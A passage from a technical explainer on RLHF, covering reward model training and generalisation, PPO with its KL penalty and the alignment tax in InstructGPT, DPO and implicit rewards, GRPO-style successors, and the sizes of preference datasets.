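where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The odds that $i$ wins are $p_i / p_j = e^{r_i - r_j}$, so the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds. A difference of zero means an even chance, and each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

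Training looks for the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the labeller preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the first. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, if the labeller does prefer the first, and $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, if the labeller prefers the second. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is also larger in magnitude when the labeller prefers the second answer (0.73, compared with 0.27), but it never falls to zero in either case.

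Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction and loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2, because both depend only on the difference between the scores. The comparisons therefore leave the zero point of the scale undetermined. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by a constant so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. This shift does not make scores comparable between prompts, however. Labellers only compared answers to the same prompt, so adding five points to every answer about tax law, but not to other answers, would not change the loss either.

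The formula also assumes that people's preferences are consistent across pairs. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time, because the differences in score add up. No set of scores can fit a group in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

For Llama 2, an open language model, Meta also recorded how strongly labellers preferred the winning answer. It added a margin to the loss, which required a larger score difference when the preference was stronger. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as training scaled up.

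### Why a single pass could overfit

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, a single training pass was enough to make the reward model overfit.

Each answer in a ranking of $K$ appears in up to $K - 1$ pairs, so with nine answers, the model can update on the same text eight times within a single epoch. Suppose the labeller's favourite is a poem about a lighthouse. The first time the poem comes up, the model can only predict the result from what it has learned about good poems in general. By the fifth time, it may have learned that the lighthouse poem wins, and it can then get the pair right regardless of the other answer. This lowers the training loss but doesn't help the model judge new poems.

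The researchers fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single item in a batch, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The network scores each answer once, uses that score in all of the answer's pairs, and makes one update that takes them all into account. The lighthouse poem now affects the parameters once per epoch. Accuracy and loss on the validation data both improved greatly. The method is also cheaper, because the network processes nine texts per prompt instead of the 72 it would process if it scored both answers afresh for each pair. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as one with four.

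Each batch contained 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 comparisons. One epoch over the 33,207 training prompts therefore takes only about 520 updates. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for more than one epoch quickly increased the validation loss.

In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving over many epochs even as the validation loss rose. One likely reason for the difference is that a demonstration gives the model many tokens to learn from, while a comparison provides only a label for the preferred answer. A network with billions of parameters can easily memorise such labels.

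Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, argue that the loss itself causes overfitting when some comparisons are rare. In their simplest example, three answers have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between the first two scores. The third answer, though worse than the first, has a 27% chance of winning their single comparison. Whichever answer wins, the loss keeps falling as its score rises further above the other's, so training to the end would make the gap infinite. If the third answer wins, it gets the highest score of all, and a policy trained only to maximise the score would always give it.

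Stopping after one epoch limits how far such gaps can grow. Zhu and colleagues propose softening the labels instead. After each epoch, their method moves the recorded result of each comparison towards the reward model's current prediction. Rare comparisons then lose most of their influence, while the model still learns from frequent ones. This worked better than the standard loss in their simulations and their tests on neural networks.

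The three-answer example exaggerates the problem for language models, where all scores depend on the same parameters, so one score can't easily go to infinity on its own. But the example's data is realistic, because OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so nearly every pair in its dataset was judged only once.

Training the reward model for one epoch is still the most common practice, according to Lambert, but this rule may be too strict. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on 18 combinations of starting model and data, and for eight of those combinations, the model that scored best on their benchmark had trained for two epochs. Some of the reward models that later produced good policies had also trained for more than one epoch.

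These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Ouyang and colleagues report the loss, while Malik and colleagues report the accuracy, meaning how often the right answer gets the highest score. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B. A score difference of 1 then gives an average loss of 0.58. If further training increases the difference to 3, the average loss rises to 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 the model would get by scoring both answers equally. But A still has the higher score, so the accuracy is unchanged.

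### Why OpenAI used a small one

OpenAI trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. This instability also affected the next stage, because OpenAI used the reward model to initialize a second network, which estimates expected reward for the reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO. Making both networks that large would also have required much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and led to policies that were just as strong.

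Some developers now use a reward model much larger than the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Malik and colleagues found that larger reward models scored better on their benchmark, although a higher score does not guarantee a better policy.

### Does it work for other labellers?

A reward model might learn the habits of the people who ranked its training data. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, then trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, holding out each group in turn. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over chance when tested on held-out labellers.

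The reward model's accuracy of 72.4% was close to the rate at which two of OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other, 72.6%. If the two figures are comparable, the model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have. If the labellers disagreed because they were choosing at random between equally good answers, the highest accuracy any model could have achieved is about 73%. If they were making random mistakes, it is about 84%.

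The second test evaluated the finished policy. The unscreened labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did.

Both tests are evidence that the models did not merely fit a few individuals' quirks, but they provide little evidence about people in general. The five groups all came from one screened team and worked from the same instructions. OpenAI hired the separate group through Upwork and Scale AI, as it had the screened team. Neither test used a random sample of OpenAI's customers or of the public.

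The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy. The training labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but even a person with quite different tastes would probably choose an answer to their question over a list of more questions. Comparing two good assistants with different styles would have been a harder test. Ouyang and colleagues describe their experiment as preliminary and call for work with broader groups.

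### New wording, new prompts

After training, a reward model may face new kinds of prompts and answers as well as different people. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which a reward model had 72.3% accuracy on familiar kinds of prompts and answers. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. The second drop may overstate the reward model's weakness, since random words can spoil a good answer and make the original label wrong. The survey also reports that the reward implicit in a policy trained by DPO, a method without a separate reward model, generalizes less well to another model's answers.

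*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench, a widely used 2024 benchmark of prompts with one better and one worse answer. It applies 28 kinds of change intended to preserve which answer is better, such as paraphrasing everything, adding typos or putting quotation marks around both answers. The ten reward models they tested had all scored near the top of RewardBench, but accuracy dropped substantially across models and kinds of change, in many cases to below chance.

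A reward model can score well on the maths problems in RewardBench by relying on the format of the answer instead of its correctness. The correct solution always gave its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. On chat prompts, an ordinary reward model fell from 93.6% on the original benchmark to 78.3% on the altered one, while theirs fell from 90.5% to 82.6%. The training also helped with other kinds of change, such as typos. When they used each reward model to choose a language model's answers, those chosen with the new one won up to 59% of comparisons, even though it had scored lower on the original benchmark.

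Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench, and leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased messages from real users to chatbots. In most of its six parts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

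Precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", were the hardest part. The model with the best overall score got 98% on staying on topic but only 66% on precise instructions, and many others scored below 50%. This weakness can carry over to the policy. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of general chat quality by 18 points but lowered its score on IFEval, the test of explicit instructions, by 21. Its developers attribute the drop partly to the reward model favouring qualities that people like over strict compliance. They reversed it with further training in which a program checked whether responses followed the instructions.

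### Does a higher benchmark score give a better policy?

A reward model's accuracy is only loosely related to the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) similarly concludes, from trial and error, that a higher score on a reward model benchmark does not necessarily lead to a better trained model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but policy quality varied a lot even when accuracy was similar.

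The connection between a reward model's benchmark score and downstream performance is stronger when the reward model only chooses among finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, with no further training. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills.

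They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, starting from one that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies that averaged around 60.

PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even within the same broad family. For this reason, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on a different mix of prompts from the one used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model and train their own version instead of downloading the finished model.

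Downloading a reward model is convenient, and developers still do it. The last stage of *Rufus-Air* uses 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset. It does not use the dataset's human preference labels, and all its rewards come from an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. That model scored 78% on RewardBench 2 overall but 50% on precise instructions.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the weak connection. Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but some of these errors affect reinforcement learning more than others. Training mainly raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average and that the policy already produces fairly often. If the reward model puts two terrible answers in the wrong order, training will usually make both less likely anyway. A wrong score also has little effect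 if the policy almost never produces that answer.

Some errors in the reward even help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The mediocre answer was much more likely at the start. With the true rewards, the policy first put nearly all its probability on the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time. When the mediocre answer had an incorrect reward of −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

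Shang and colleagues turned this into a new measure of accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ordering if the inferior answers all score below the policy's average. They tested it by training each of four small language models with 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement was below 0.4 and in some settings negative. The main experiments used another reward model in place of people's true preferences, so the exact figures may not hold for human judges. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences, reports that its scores match the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

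A fixed set of test answers is also limited because the policy's answers change during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a small artificial problem. The reward model was accurate on the starting policy's outputs but quickly became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. The researchers retrained the reward model, giving more weight to comparisons of outputs that the current policy was likely to produce. This made it more accurate again on those outputs, and after three rounds of training the policy was close to the best possible.

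## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The third stage uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the policy on the reward model's scores. The policy starts as the model that Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned for two epochs.

### One training step

Suppose the training program draws a customer's prompt asking for a polite reply to someone whose parcel is late. The policy generates a 200-token answer, picking each token at random according to its probabilities. Without this randomness, it would generate the same answer every time, and there would be nothing to compare that answer with. The reward model takes the prompt and the finished answer and outputs a score, say 1.3.

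The program then measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point on this answer. It calculates the probability of the same 200 tokens under the policy and under a frozen copy of the starting model, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. It multiplies the result by a coefficient, 0.02 for InstructGPT, to get the KL penalty, which it subtracts from the score. If the log ratio is 20, the penalty is 0.4 and the final reward is 0.9. In practice the program applies the penalty token by token and adds the reward model's score at the last token, but the total is the same.

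A log ratio of 50 lowers the reward by one point. It means the answer has become $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, times as likely, but spread evenly over 200 tokens, this makes each token only 28% more likely. If labellers would choose an answer over a rival half the time, they would choose an answer scoring one point higher 73% of the time against the same rival. The penalty therefore allows quite large changes in how the policy writes.

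In each round, the policy wrote 512 answers. PPO then split them into eight groups of 64 and made one update from each. The full run used 256,000 answers, or 500 rounds and 4,000 updates. With about 31,000 distinct prompts, each prompt came up about eight times. The policy wrote a new answer each time, so unlike in eight epochs of supervised fine-tuning, it had no fixed text to memorise. The smallest model gained nothing from a longer run.

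### How PPO decides what to change

Scores are not comparable between prompts, so whether 0.9 is a good score depends on the prompt. PPO therefore needs an estimate of the score the policy usually gets on that prompt.

The value function supplies this estimate. It is a fourth network, alongside the policy, the frozen starting model and the reward model. The reward model scores finished answers, whereas the value function predicts at every token how much reward, minus the KL penalty, the rest of the answer will bring. It learns by comparing its predictions with the rewards that follow.

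If the value function predicted a reward of 0.6 for the parcel prompt, an answer that earned 0.9 did better than expected, so PPO makes it more likely. If the prediction was 1.5, PPO makes the same answer less likely. The actual reward minus the predicted reward is called the *advantage*.

Predicting at every token also helps PPO estimate how much each part of an answer contributed to the reward. For the question about France's capital, the prediction might be 0.2 before the policy names a city, then rise to 1.0 if it writes "Paris" or fall to −0.8 if it writes "Lyon". PPO attributes most of that change to the city name. Its estimate also includes later changes in the prediction, because the value function can be wrong.

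These advantages are rough estimates from a few hundred answers, and one large update based on them can ruin a policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a simple way to limit the damage. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and let $A_t$ be the token's advantage. For each token, PPO maximises

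$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. OpenAI used these limits for InstructGPT.

Suppose a token had a probability of 10% when the policy generated it. On this batch, PPO's objective gives an incentive to raise that probability only up to 12% if the token's advantage is positive, and to lower it only down to 8% if the advantage is negative. If an earlier update moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula keeps the unclipped term, so PPO can still correct the mistake. Clipping doesn't set a hard limit, because all tokens depend on the same parameters and an update meant for one token can push another past 12%.

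Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with clipping averaged 0.82. Without any limit on the updates, the average was −0.39, mainly because one task went very badly. Penalising each update's KL divergence from the previous policy gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74.

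Clipping and the KL penalty in RLHF both keep the policy close to an earlier version, but they use different versions. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch of answers. Because that version changes with every batch, small changes could still add up to a very large one. The KL penalty limits this total change by comparing the policy with the model from before any reinforcement learning.

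### The full objective

Ouyang and colleagues added one more term, which rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The complete quantity that training tries to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\phi}\!\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

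- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The first average is over customer prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the policy writes to them.
- $\pi_\phi$ is the policy, and $\phi$ stands for its parameters, the only ones this objective is used to adjust.
- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. Its parameters $\theta$ stay fixed.
- $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the frozen starting model.
- $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, 0.02.
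- $z$ is a passage from $D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$, the text used to pretrain GPT-3.
- $\gamma$ is the weight on predicting that text, 27.8.

The log ratio can be negative for a single answer, which turns the penalty into a small bonus. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, after which the penalty is named. This average is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability.

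The researchers called the models trained with $\gamma = 0$ "PPO" and those trained with the extra term "PPO-ptx". The name InstructGPT normally refers to PPO-ptx. People rated the answers highest when $\beta$ was around 0.01 to 0.02, and rated them poorly when there was no KL penalty or when $\beta$ was 2.

### What a coefficient of 0.02 allows

If we leave out the pretraining term, we can write down the policy that training would reach if it ran perfectly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on this known result:

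$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective for a prompt $x$ gives $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

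Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and one scores 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.02$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by $e^{0.1/0.02} = e^5$, or about 148, so it would write that answer 99.3% of the time. Yet a gap of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted probability of only 52.5% that a labeller would prefer it. Even if the starting model had been ten times as likely to write the other answer, the ideal policy would still write the higher-scoring one about 94% of the time.

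So when labellers are almost evenly split between two answers, the ideal policy almost always gives the same one. The formula gives this result whether the 0.1 reflects a real preference or an error in the reward model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from settling on a single high-scoring answer. With a coefficient of 0.02, the penalty does both only weakly.

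InstructGPT probably stopped well short of the ideal policy. When two answers' rewards differ by one point, reaching that policy requires changing their odds by a factor of $e^{50}$, and the run made only 4,000 updates. Both the penalty and the length of training therefore limit the policy. No one can calculate the ideal policy directly either, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer.

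### What the training achieved

InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 of the same size comes from a test that gave GPT-3 only the customer's prompt. GPT-3 does better if the prompt begins with a few examples of instructions and good answers. For a fairer comparison, two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such opening, and the team used the one with the highest reward model score. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with the examples added.

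Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model gives a better idea of what the comparisons and reinforcement learning added to the demonstrations. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time and to GPT-3 with examples 71% of the time. Despite these similar rates, the supervised model, trained for 16 epochs on the demonstrations, came out ahead of GPT-3 with examples when the researchers measured every model against the same baseline.

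The customers' prompts had been written for earlier InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

Labellers also checked for invented facts in *closed-domain* tasks, such as summarising a passage, where the answer should use only information from the prompt. They found some in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. These figures compare the start and end of the whole process, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw false answers based on common myths, InstructGPT was truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3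 of the same size, even though labellers much preferred its answers.

Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine performing $10^{15}$ calculations per second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640, so reinforcement learning used about 1.6% as much computing as pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was better value than building a larger model. Lambert reports that developers have rapidly increased the computing they use after pretraining, especially for reinforcement learning, so the 1.6% figure does not reflect current practice.

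### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some tasks GPT-3 could already do. Ouyang and colleagues call this an *alignment tax* and worry that a high tax would give developers a reason to prefer models that are more capable but follow instructions less well.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public benchmarks. SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about passages, and those in DROP often require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a text. "With examples" means that the prompt included solved examples.

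| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

With examples in the prompt, mixing in pretraining text recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, the model trained this way scored higher than GPT-3. Without examples, mixing in pretraining text recovered very little of the lost performance on DROP.

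Some of that remaining loss may be due to style. DROP scores an answer by its word overlap with a short reference. If the reference is "25 to 44", the reply "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" gets half marks because six of its nine words are extra. The supervised model's results fit this explanation. It scored far below GPT-3 without examples, but slightly above it when given examples that showed the expected format.

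The pretraining term works because it applies directly to the text on which GPT-3 learned these skills. For every answer the policy wrote, the program also trained it on eight passages of pretraining text. The term therefore penalises updates that raise the reward but make the policy worse at predicting, say, French text. The extra passages doubled the training time but did not change labellers' preferences much. The benefit also shrank somewhat with longer training. In a run twice as long, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

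Strengthening the KL penalty, which looks like a simpler remedy, did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and the reward fell sharply. A stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to a model that still has the skills. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, without the pretraining term and with the original GPT-3 as the model to stay close to. They raised $\beta$ as far as 2, 100 times its usual value.

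The likely reason is that the program measures the KL penalty only on answers to customers' prompts. A policy can stay close to GPT-3 when it writes an advert and still drift when it translates French, because the penalty is not measured on any French passages. The larger penalty limits the changes that training is meant to make and protects other skills only indirectly. The policy had also changed during supervised fine-tuning, before the penalty applied.

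### Training on comparisons directly

PPO takes a lot of compute and is awkward to run. It needs four networks, the policy has to generate hundreds of thousands of answers, and the wrong settings can make training fail. Without the pretraining mix, for example, every run of the two smaller InstructGPT models diverged when the learning rate was above about 0.000008.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids most of this by training the policy on the comparisons themselves. It uses the equation above that expresses the reward in terms of the ideal policy. Any policy can be read as the ideal policy for some reward, and up to a constant for each prompt, that reward is

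$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The missing constant, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the part nobody can calculate. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. DPO puts this *implicit reward* into the ordinary reward model loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

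As before, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other. Training adjusts the policy's probabilities until they predict the labellers' choices. It requires no separate reward model or value function, and the policy doesn't generate answers during training.

At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance that the labeller prefers $y_w$ is 50%. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the preferred answer by 4 and lowers that of the other by 6. The implicit rewards are then 0.4 and −0.6, and the predicted chance is 73%. Each update pushes the two probabilities further apart, but the loss weights the update less as the prediction improves. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

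The loss would be the same if the two log probabilities had fallen by 2 and 12. DPO can therefore make the preferred answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log probability falls more. The lost probability then shifts to answers that nobody compared. In PPO, the reward model would score such answers once the policy started generating them, but standard DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons.

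In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and was at least as good at summarising and answering single questions.

### Why the implicit reward generalises differently

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, because $\hat r$ scores any answer. Several studies found that such implicit reward models rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than ordinary reward models do, even though both can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced much of the difference to how each computes its score.

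An ordinary reward model scores an answer using the network's internal state after the network has read the answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to produce similar internal states, so what the model learns about one wording carries over to another. An implicit reward is a sum of changes in the log probabilities of particular tokens. If training makes an answer more likely to open with "Yes", it has to make other openings less likely, including "Absolutely", so an answer that opens with "Absolutely" can score lower even if it means the same thing.

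Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these answers perfectly, including for new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the wrong paraphrase.

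The gap was smaller on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat. The averages below cover six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Test answers | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Implicit rewards were less reliable when the wording changed but, as the last row shows, more reliable when the subject changed. This goes against the idea that they simply generalise worse. Razin and colleagues do not have a full explanation for the result on new subjects, and it did not hold in general. When they trained on maths instead, both kinds of model were close to guessing on chat and code.

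Some researchers had suggested another explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. Their implicit reward models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99% of the time on new puzzles, although they could not produce a single correct route.

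All of this concerns accuracy at ranking answers. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that whether DPO or PPO produces the better policy is a separate question, but they suggest that reliance on particular wordings could also hold back policies trained with DPO.

### What laboratories report using

The companies behind the best-known models publish little about their algorithms, so the clearest accounts come from developers of open models. Lambert's survey of these accounts shows a move away from the form of PPO that OpenAI used.

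The most influential replacement is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and used to train its 2025 reasoning model, R1. GRPO has no value function, which saves memory and avoids a training step that is difficult to do well with language models. Instead, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

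Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise when the rewards come from a reward model. Rewards of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 give the same advantages in GRPO as the example above, even though their differences are much smaller and may be pure noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

Two further methods, GSPO and CISPO, change the clipping. Under PPO and GRPO, a token whose probability has already moved too far stops contributing to the update, and this can include a rare token that marks a key step in the reasoning. GSPO applies the limit to the whole answer, while CISPO limits each token's weight but lets every token contribute. Lambert says both methods came from organisations training very large models that use only part of the network for each token. He explains that the ratios for single tokens are especially unstable in these models.

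The rewards have changed too. Most of R1's reinforcement learning used problems whose answers a program could check. Reward models trained on preferences were used only in the last stage, alongside more of these problems. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models were trained in a similar way.

More recent recipes often train several specialists, for example in maths or coding, and then combine them. In *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, a single student model writes answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. Xiaomi was the first to document the full process, for its MiMo-V2-Flash model. According to Lambert, Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each use more than ten specialists, and Kimi K3 uses nine. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before the distillation. Reinforcement learning still trains the specialists, but the final model learns from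 other models' probabilities instead of from a reward.

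## How much preference data is needed, and of what kind

PPO and DPO both depend on preference data, and published projects have used anywhere from tens of thousands to tens of millions of comparisons. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two answers at each turn. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead pooled public datasets from more than 40 sources and relied mainly on AI models to check the labels. According to Lambert, the largest recent releases of human preference data are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, which include HelpSteer3. MultiPref, described in *ResponseRank* (2025), is smaller, but four people judged every pair.

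| Dataset | Year | Prompts | Pairs | Who judged the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues' summaries | 2020 | – | about 65,000 | People |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,207 | 200,000 to 1.2 million, before removing ties | People |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH-RLHF) | 2022 | – | about 161,000 | People |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | – | about 1.4 million | People |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 5,323 | 10,461 | People, four per pair |
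| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | – | 38,459 | People |
| Liu and colleagues' Skywork data | 2025 | – | 26 million, selected from 40 million | Mostly AI models |

A dash marks datasets that developers usually describe only by their number of pairs. Even these counts can differ. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the public training set, probably because the two answers in each pair were counted separately. *Rufus-Air* lists 112,052 examples for the same dataset.

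Prompts, pairs and labeller hours measure different things. The number of prompts limits how many kinds of request the reward model can learn about. More pairs on the same prompt teach it finer distinctions between answers, and more labels on the same pair make that one judgement more reliable. MultiPref has 5,000 prompts, 10,000 pairs and 42,000 judgements, so its reported size depends on which of these is counted. InstructGPT's million pairs come from only 33,000 rankings, so their number isn't directly comparable to Llama 2's.

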